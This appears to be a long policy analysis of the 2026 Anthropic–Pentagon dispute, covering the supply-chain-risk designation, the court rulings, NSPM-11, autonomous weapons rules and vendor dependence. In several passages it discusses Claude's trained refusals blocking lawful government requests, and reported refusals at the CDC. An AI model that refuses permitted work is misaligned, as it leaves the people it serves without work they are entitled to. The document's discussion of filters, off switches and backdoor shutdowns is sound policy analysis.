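Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. GSA suspended Claude on its government AI platform, and the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic screen nuclear questions, sent the company stop-work orders.

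Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on March 2 explaining why Anthropic was a risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates this order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, dates it to March 6.

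### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth had used two laws at once. The older, section 3252 of Title 10, followed an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified Pentagon networks, according to the legal publication Lawfare. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The newer, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use.

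Both laws let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its sensitive systems, including as a subcontractor, but only if the secretary finds that this is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Neither law mentions a company's refusal to accept a contract term.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It had to sue twice because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The other case, in San Francisco, covered the older law, Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

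### The government's case

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The best reason for going further, with a designation, is that much of the military got Claude through other companies' products, such as Palantir's. If the Pentagon had only ended its own agreement with Anthropic, Claude could have stayed in those products. The government's lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but that a designation did.

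The Pentagon also had to explain why it considered Claude dangerous. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed a red line. Anthropic can't do this, because once it gives the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government eventually said that real-time access was not its true concern.

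A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being able to switch Claude off. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution that includes respect for privacy and political freedom, and the model keeps this training wherever it runs. An analyst might ask Claude to match thousands of intercepted calls to a list of names while soldiers wait for the result. Claude could mistake this for mass surveillance and refuse, even if nobody at Anthropic had intervened. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but no test can include every request that will come up in a war.

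The government also argued that Anthropic could secretly train the next version of the model to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments". Anthropic had openly declared some lawful missions unacceptable, which gave it a possible motive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, may create an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

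The government denied that it was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Government lawyers said that the company had promoted AI safety for years and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. They argued that officials would not have kept negotiating after the company went public if they had wanted to punish speech. *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that the Pentagon also told the D.C. Circuit that the designation was limited in scope.

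The argument about trained refusals is serious, but it applies to every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. In San Francisco, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers' remaining argument was that they did not trust Anthropic.

### Judge Lin finds retaliation

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and issued a final ruling against most of them in August. Her main finding was that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects.

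To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin thought the officials had come close to saying that it was. Hegseth had accused the company in his post of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

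The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years, and had given the company a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. No record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers also weakened their case by saying that Anthropic might tamper with a model regardless of what its contract said. If that was the real fear, signing the contract would not have removed it, so the refusal to sign could hardly explain the punishment.

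At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the older law. In her view, Congress was worried about covert attacks, which are quite different from a company openly insisting on a contract term. She thought the government's behavior showed it did not really fear sabotage. Michael had called a deal "very close" two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, and officials were soon discussing how to use Mythos.

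The Pentagon had also skipped several required steps. It had to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his six identical letters to committees. Its own regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. Lin held that the government should also have warned the company and let it respond before imposing the penalties.

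The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorized it. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and to choose any supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit defers to the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets vital technology during a war, according to MeriTalk. At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk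 Label* (2026).

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks. These restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

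This is close to the stronger version of the government's argument. Katsas did not need to find that Anthropic was plotting anything, because a military that can't predict whether a tool will work has a problem even if the tool's maker is honest.

The evidence for this uncertainty was weaker than it sounds. Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon mostly used Claude Gov, which Anthropic had designed to refuse less. Lin also found that Anthropic's contractual limits were not technically enforced on Pentagon systems. If an officer had broken the surveillance rule, the contract would not have made Claude stop, although its training might have.

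Katsas also rejected the claim about speech, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. He found the procedure fair because the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a chance to object. The 2018 law allows the government to delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic reported receiving the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration on June 4, three months after the exclusion took effect.

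Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The same panel had refused to suspend the exclusion in April. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, so the judges did not split along party lines.

### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts did not directly contradict each other on everything, because they were reviewing different actions under different laws.

| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
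|---|---|---|
| Which actions did the court review? | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older law | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What was the main danger? | Secret sabotage, for which there was no evidence | Built-in restrictions and doubt about whether Claude would perform |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
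| Was the procedure fair? | No, because Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The wording of the laws explains some of the difference. One law refers to an "adversary" and the other to a "person". A US company with a top secret clearance is a person, but it is hard to call it an adversary because it argued about a contract. The second law also uses "manipulate", which is broader than the first law's "subvert". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to other kinds of threat.

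The wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The timing gives Katsas some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation over the contract term on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused. Amodei could apparently have avoided the designation by signing. But Lin has a good explanation for how far the government went. Wanting more flexible contract terms doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a boot supplier couldn't use it. Anthropic probably lost its place at the Pentagon because it refused the term, and suffered the wider bans because it had argued in public.

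Katsas's reasoning could also affect companies that never argue with the Pentagon. OpenAI's safety stack, for example, is also a restriction built into the product. If such restrictions can make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon can choose which suppliers to exclude on that basis.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.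 The exclusion remains in force for now.

### The phaseout and the losses

After March 26, Lin's injunction protected Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the ban on commercial activity, but not from the exclusion under the 2018 law. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, but defense contractors still could not use it for Pentagon work.

The 180 days ran out at the start of September. That month the Pentagon said that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and that Claude was no longer in Palantir's Maven Smart System. It is unclear whether the NSA, which was reportedly using Mythos in April, also stopped. But if the Pentagon's statement is broadly right, it removed Claude from its main systems in about six months, during a war.

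In evidence to Lin, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That total is at least a thousand times the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon had committed in its 2025 agreement with the company.

Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a court for help, but the government offered no evidence against them. The losses it could document by then were smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic because they worried about being associated with it. A venture capital firm linked to Donald Trump Jr. also dropped a planned investment of hundreds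 of millions of dollars.

The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the designation. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the broadest measures. She was right that the growth doesn't show what the bans would have done, but it suggests that Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon's business as long as its other customers stayed.

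### What the refusal cost and won

Anthropic did not get its two limits into a new contract because the Pentagon had other suppliers. The company did have some leverage. Hegseth admired its model enough to consider using the law to take it, and Michael was still exchanging drafts after he had called the company a threat.

The refusal also did little to convince officials that the two uses were dangerous, and they treated it as political. Hegseth had privately called the company's concerns understandable. Three days later he attributed them to "Silicon Valley ideology", and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

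The case is better evidence of Anthropic's independence. Amodei knew about the threatened designation when he refused, and could not have known that a judge would block much of the damage within a month. Anthropic could take that risk because it had many customers outside the government, and it could afford to fight two lawsuits at once. At the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and only one supported the government. The groups supporting Anthropic included former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians.

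A smaller company would have less protection. Suppose a developer earns $40 million a year, with $4 million from the Pentagon and $20 million from private companies that also do defense work. If it refuses a contract term and loses only the Pentagon's business, its revenue falls by 10 percent. If it also loses half of its revenue from the defense contractors, the drop is 35 percent, and if it loses all of that revenue, the drop is 60 percent. The developer might run out of money before a court ruled.

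Contractors may well drop a designated supplier even where the law doesn't require it. The exclusion covers their work for the Pentagon, so in principle they can keep using Claude for everything else. But keeping a banned model out of one part of a business takes effort, and they could lose a defense contract over a mistake. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

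Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Her ruling should reassure them about the most extreme measures, such as a ban on all commercial activity. But as long as the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a small developer's lawyers can't promise that the company will lose only the contract if it refuses politely.

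## What became of safety in US security policy

Anthropic's dispute was over a single contract, but defenders of supplying the government hope that officials who listen to a supplier will then write better rules for everyone. In 2026 the White House replaced its main policy on AI in national security and ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, and Congress began writing its own limits on military AI. If contracts give suppliers influence over safety policy, at least some of these decisions should be safer than they would have been without the suppliers.

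### The memorandum of October 2024

President Joe Biden signed the earlier policy, known as NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* records that its full title ends with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". The memorandum urged agencies to adopt AI faster, and it made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary tests of new models. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

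Developers had sold the government very little by then, though OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed two months earlier to let the institute test their models. They may well have helped shape the policy, but they didn't need defense contracts to do it.

### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework and its banned uses. Its fifteen addressees do not include the secretary of commerce, whose department houses the AI Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Instead, the memorandum gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security systems.

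In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House said the old memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Both memorandums favored adoption, but the new one has fewer fixed prohibitions.

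Much of its language is nevertheless what a safety researcher would want. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must give priority to research on all four qualities. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness means continuing to do so when conditions change. The model that mistakes buses for troop carriers at night would fail on robustness if its makers had tested it only by day. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system.

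The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives", without specifying whose objectives. AI developers work hard on steerability because a model that pursues goals nobody gave it could be dangerous. But a perfectly steerable model would also follow an order to build a file on every American who had attended a protest. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some orders, and an official could see that training as a safety feature or as a failure of steerability.

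The table sorts the main provisions by their likely effects.

| Provision | Safety as developers define it | Developers' business | Developers' say over use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | Helps | Favors companies that can demonstrate these qualities | Falls if "steerable" excludes trained refusals |
| No company may be able to disable a system or materially change it without approval | Mixed | Makes updates slower | Falls |
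| Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated contrary pattern | Little direct effect | Hurts companies that refuse, helps their rivals | Falls |
| Waivers of up to one year | Can keep testing and threat sharing going | Preserves some sales | Officials decide |
| No unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Mostly repeats existing law | Little effect | No new power to refuse |
| Partnerships against model theft | Helps | Protects the developers' lead | Little effect |
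| Rapid adoption of models from several vendors | May leave less time for testing | More sales | Falls, because replacing a vendor gets easier |

The termination rule applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, which include adopting AI quickly and keeping ideological bias out of it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected the government to turn these policies into contract requirements. The memorandum does not define how many violations make a pattern, so an official could find one if a developer declined to supply a model for unsupervised drones one year and refused to remove a filter the next. The rule also covers subcontractors, so selling through Palantir would not protect the developer.

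The phrase "to the maximum extent permissible by law" limits the rule somewhat. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience and pay for the work already done, but it can end one for default only if the contractor failed to do something the contract required.

Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for purposes that include testing and sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Officials evidently expected to need some companies they disapproved of. An exception would suit a case like the NSA's reported use of Mythos, in which an agency wants a model from a company the Pentagon has excluded.

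The surveillance ban offers developers much less than it seems to, because it covers "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance that was still lawful. The office with location histories from two million phones could keep analyzing them unless a law or court stopped it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights. This criticism seems fair when applied to lawfully purchased data.

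The provision on model theft comes closest to a request developers had made. It gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These could include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, jointly attacking models to find weaknesses and protecting data centers. In March 2025, before its direct Pentagon award, Anthropic had asked the White House for classified channels between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies and for faster security clearances. The memorandum also mentions distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had each accused Chinese developers of this in February 2026.

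Preventing model theft serves safety, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards, and it also protects the company's most valuable asset. Officials had their own reasons to prevent theft, and NSM-25 had already directed agencies to protect American developers from foreign spying. If Anthropic's request helped, it did so about three months after the company lost its place at the Pentagon. The partnerships don't require a defense contract.

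Anthropic had also asked the government in 2025 to build up its ability to test powerful models for national security risks. NSPM-11 orders plenty of testing, but it covers the systems that agencies themselves use. A model could pass every test of whether it works well for an analyst and still be able to help a terrorist make a weapon.

### Filters and the power to switch a model off

The rule on disabling models is the hardest part of NSPM-11 to reconcile with the developers' safety methods. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that troops depend on. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come directly after "materially modify" and may apply either to modifications alone or to the whole list.

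Suppose OpenAI supplies a model with a filter that blocks requests to choose targets from drone video. The Pentagon tests and accepts the filter, which later blocks a lawful request during a mission. If prior approval lifts the ban only for modifications, the rule may prohibit the filter even though the Pentagon agreed to it, at least if OpenAI still runs it. If approval lifts the ban for everything on the list, the filter is allowed. The fact sheet supports this more permissive reading, since it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval", although it can't change the order it describes.

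Updates would cause trouble even under the permissive reading. Safety filters need frequent repair because people keep finding ways around them. When government testers found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If officials took two weeks to approve a similar fix on a classified network, a known flaw would remain there in the meantime. Small repairs might not count as "material", but the memorandum doesn't define the term.

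A switch that let the developer remotely cut off the Pentagon's access to the model would clearly break the rule, but monitoring would not, because reading the logs doesn't stop anyone from using the model. A developer with cleared staff and permission to see the requests could report misuse, but it would have to persuade an official to act.

So a safety stack is compatible with the rule if the government has approved it and approves any material changes. OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its stack is much harder to reconcile with the rule. The company could still decide what it offers the Pentagon, but it would not have full discretion over what happens to a model once troops rely on it.

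The safety argument for the rule is that a hostile state that broke into the developer's systems could use an off switch too, and that an officer can't plan an operation around a tool that might stop working midway. The argument against it is that it could delay the response to dangers discovered later. If a developer found, months after delivery, that someone had hidden a backdoor in a model, it would want to shut the model down at once, but under NSPM-11 it would first have to reach an official with the authority to agree. The developer and the government could prepare by agreeing in advance on who could approve an emergency shutdown and how quickly they had to answer.

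### The autonomous weapons directive

NSPM-11 also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive requires senior officials to review many weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use, but it does not ban such weapons. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applied this process to particular weapons.

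Anthropic's proposed limit on fully autonomous weapons was therefore stricter than the government's own policy. Adopting it would have been a large policy change, and nothing in NSPM-11 suggests making it. The memorandum calls for an update that helps the Pentagon adopt AI deliberately and respects the chain of command.

The 90-day deadline fell on September 3, 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive, so it can't yet be counted as a gain or a loss for safety. The plans for using such weapons are more visible. On September 30, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already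 has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days was enough to study the risks. In a letter in June, he asked how the new directive would keep autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also worried that an accident could lead other countries to close their bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident. He had received no reply when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* later that month.

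A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human operator had "always been in the loop" under the directive. The 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it doesn't define, and doesn't require a human operator in the loop. Officials could make the directive match the statement by requiring a human decision, which would make it stricter than the 2023 text.

Others wanted a revision for different reasons. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that any AI policy could be out of date within six months and had to take account of what adversaries were doing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. This might bring a model in a distant data center under weapons rules, even if the attacking drone had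 no AI on board.

Michael Horowitz, who led the work on the 2023 version, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. He thought Congress could help by setting out in law the human role in decisions to use force.

CSIS points out that NSPM-11 gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle by requiring a review every year. Each review is a chance for developers to argue for better testing and for the Pentagon to loosen rules, including any that a contract such as OpenAI's depends on.

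### Civilian contracts and the June executive order

In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard clause for civilian government AI contracts that would license agencies to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. Agencies that bought through GSA had generally inherited the limits in a developer's commercial terms. Under the clause, a benefits office could use a model for a lawful task that the developer's policy prohibited, such as making an automated decision with no human check.

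Developers had no obvious reason to request this clause. It resembles the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had ordered for the Pentagon in January. It also came just after the break with Anthropic, which suggests that officials wanted to avoid a similar dispute in civilian agencies.

An executive order in June 2026 dealt with AI more broadly. According to the White House fact sheet, its aims were to advance innovation to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States in the lead. Mythos had made the first two aims urgent that spring. Such an order could do a good deal for safety, but the officials who read Anthropic's warnings about Mythos had reason to act on them whether or not they were also the company's customers.

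### What senators put into the defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, which makes it a convenient place for rules on the military. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on June 10. The draft would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", as the Arms Control Association reported.

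The committee kept the directive's vague phrase about appropriate human judgment but added requirements that engineers could test. People must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must give its operators adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by revising its own policy.

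The Senate text would probably still allow the drone that takes orders from a model in a data center to carry out an attack that no person had approved. Supervision could consist of a person watching a screen, ready to press a stop button. But the text would require a stop button, and investigators could find out afterwards why the model had chosen the vehicle.

The bill might also have helped the engineers whose model mistook buses for troop carriers, because it would create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If an operator canceled a strike on a bus just in time, the incident would go into that record, where officials responsible for the rules could find it. The engineers would no longer have to rely on a program office that only took notes. The Pentagon's test office would check that weapons worked in realistic conditions, although the department had proposed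 cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to NOTUS, it would also forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. These provisions resemble bans in the framework that NSPM-11 had just rescinded, but as law they would be much harder for a president to remove.

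Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed banning AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee's draft bans it only from the launch decision. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several Democrats' bills. It also endorses autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

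The House committee's version is weaker. It requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the decisions to the department. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the Senate's text was still the committee version. On October 22, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits.

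Congress has already passed a smaller measure. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* describes a section of the previous year's defense law that covers legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons and notification of Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive. Notification helps Congress notice a problem but doesn't stop a weapon from being used.

Companies also sought changes to the 2027 bill. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked lawmakers to drop limits on contractors' stock buybacks and objected to a presumption that the government gets broad rights in technical data that contractors deliver. The Chamber speaks for business in general, so the letter isn't evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI wanted. It does show that a suppliers' lobby can get a hearing and use it to seek better commercial terms.

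A provision closer to AI safety would exempt AI companies from some antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. Antitrust law can punish rivals for agreeing to limit what they sell, so companies may hesitate to agree on safety standards or jointly delay a dangerous model. An exemption could remove that worry, but one that is too broad could also help them keep prices high or competitors out.

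### Who or what moved the policy

The table compares developers' known positions with other explanations for the main decisions.

| Decision | What developers had wanted | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25's testing role for the AI Safety Institute | OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to testing | Biden's existing AI policy |
| NSPM-11's rules on disabling models and ending contracts | Nothing like this; Anthropic had sought limits on use | The dispute with Anthropic, and reliance on one vendor |
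| NSPM-11's partnerships against theft | Anthropic had asked for similar help | Competition with China; similar aims in NSM-25 |
| GSA's draft clause | Developers had no obvious reason to ask for it | Hegseth's January order and the dispute with Anthropic |
| June 2026 executive order | Anthropic had warned officials about Mythos | Officials' own concern about hacking |
| Senate limits on autonomous weapons | Anthropic had sought a stricter limit in its contract | The war in Iran, and the planned rewrite of the directive |

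The change of administration is the simplest explanation for the general direction of policy. Trump's officials disliked NSM-25 and wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. But Trump had been in office for more than sixteen months when he replaced it, so a new president alone doesn't explain why he did so in June 2026 or why the new memorandum took the form it did.

The dispute with Anthropic explains the form much better. In March, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude during a war. In June, the memorandum ordered agencies to make sure no company could do this, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violated policy, and to buy from several vendors. If Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms, officials might still have wanted some of these rules but would have had less reason to make them so prominent. Anthropic probably influenced NSPM-11 more than any other supplier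 did, though mostly in ways it did not want.

Competition with China seems to underlie nearly every official argument for speed. The memorandum states that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The rivalry helps explain the rush to adopt models and the interest in protecting them from theft. But the Biden administration also worried about China and still wrote a list of banned uses, so the rivalry alone can't explain why only one president kept the list.

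Mythos explains the attention to security better than it explains the rules on military use. NSPM-11 calls for a joint strategy on AI risk that involves the Treasury, which had been warning banks about Mythos two months earlier. But a model's skill at hacking did not require the government to stop developers from limiting surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The influence of public opinion is harder to assess. The strike on an Iranian school and reports that Claude had helped organize about 1,000 attacks on the first day of the war gave people good reasons to worry about military AI. If that worry had driven the White House in June, the memorandum would probably have contained firmer limits. It may have influenced senators more. Gallego argued that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war, which voters can understand without knowing anything about AI.

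The Senate's draft is the best evidence that a developer changed policy for the better. The Arms Control Association attributes the sudden interest in legislation in part to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, along with Hegseth's January order and NSPM-11. NSPM-11 is the least likely of the three to have started it, given the dates. Trump signed it only three days before Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on defense, introduced the bill on which the committee's text is based, on June 8. Other senators had already been introducing proposals for weeks.

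By then, Anthropic was no longer in good standing with the Pentagon. It had gained the senators' attention by publicly refusing a contract term and suffering for it, rather than through private access as a trusted supplier. Some of those senators probably already wanted limits on military AI. As Hall and Deardorff would expect, the dispute was most useful to legislators who shared the company's concern, because it gave them a concrete case to show their colleagues. The Republican majority agreed to include the Democrats' text in the committee's bill.

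OpenAI and Google may have privately pressed officials for some of the same things, and their staff may have improved drafts that are still secret. But the public record contains no clear example of a current Pentagon supplier persuading officials to adopt a safety rule they had resisted.

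## How supplier and state depend on each other

A government can put pressure on AI developers even if they sell it nothing. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer, using a power that doesn't require a defense contract. Critics of defense contracts start from the claim that supplying the state makes a developer depend on it. Their argument therefore depends on how much of the state's power over developers comes from the contracts.

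### How a contract creates dependence

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organizations tend to give in to whoever controls the resources they need. Their approach, known as resource dependence theory, is based on how important a resource is, how much control the other side has over it, and whether it is available elsewhere. A resource can be important even if it costs little. For example, an office may spend almost nothing on electricity but can't work without power.

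Suppose a company whose model analyzes drone footage gets 4 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon. The payments are a trivial part of the defense budget, but the Pentagon now uses the model to sort all its footage and has no replacement. The Pentagon is then the more dependent side. If two rivals develop models that analyze the footage equally well, the Pentagon becomes less dependent on the company, even though the contract has not changed.

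The economist Oliver Williamson studied how dependence can grow after two sides sign a contract. At first, each side can choose among several partners. Once one side invests in something useful only in this relationship, the other can demand better terms because leaving has become expensive for the investor. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

For example, the drone-footage company spends $30 million on a version for classified networks. It expects $50 million from the Pentagon and $10 million in running costs, which would leave a profit of $10 million. If the Pentagon had demanded an end to the ban on night use before the company spent the $30 million, refusing would have cost the company its expected $10 million profit. If the demand comes afterwards, refusing costs $40 million, which is the $50 million payment minus the running costs the company saves.

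The company can also gain leverage over the Pentagon. Once the Pentagon has trained thousands of analysts to use the model, the company could ask for more money or insist on a new limit on its use.

### What the Pentagon's money meant to the developers

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026 and $1.16 billion for the same period of 2025. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an earlier draft of the prospectus put 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. Anthropic therefore took in about $19.7 billion from July 2025 through June 2026, the first year of its Pentagon agreement.

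*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. This figure is less official because it comes from an audited statement that became public through a journalist rather than a filing.

| Company and period | Revenue | $200 million ceiling as a share | $2 million committed at signing as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | 17% | 0.17% |
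| Anthropic, all of 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | 4% | 0.04% |
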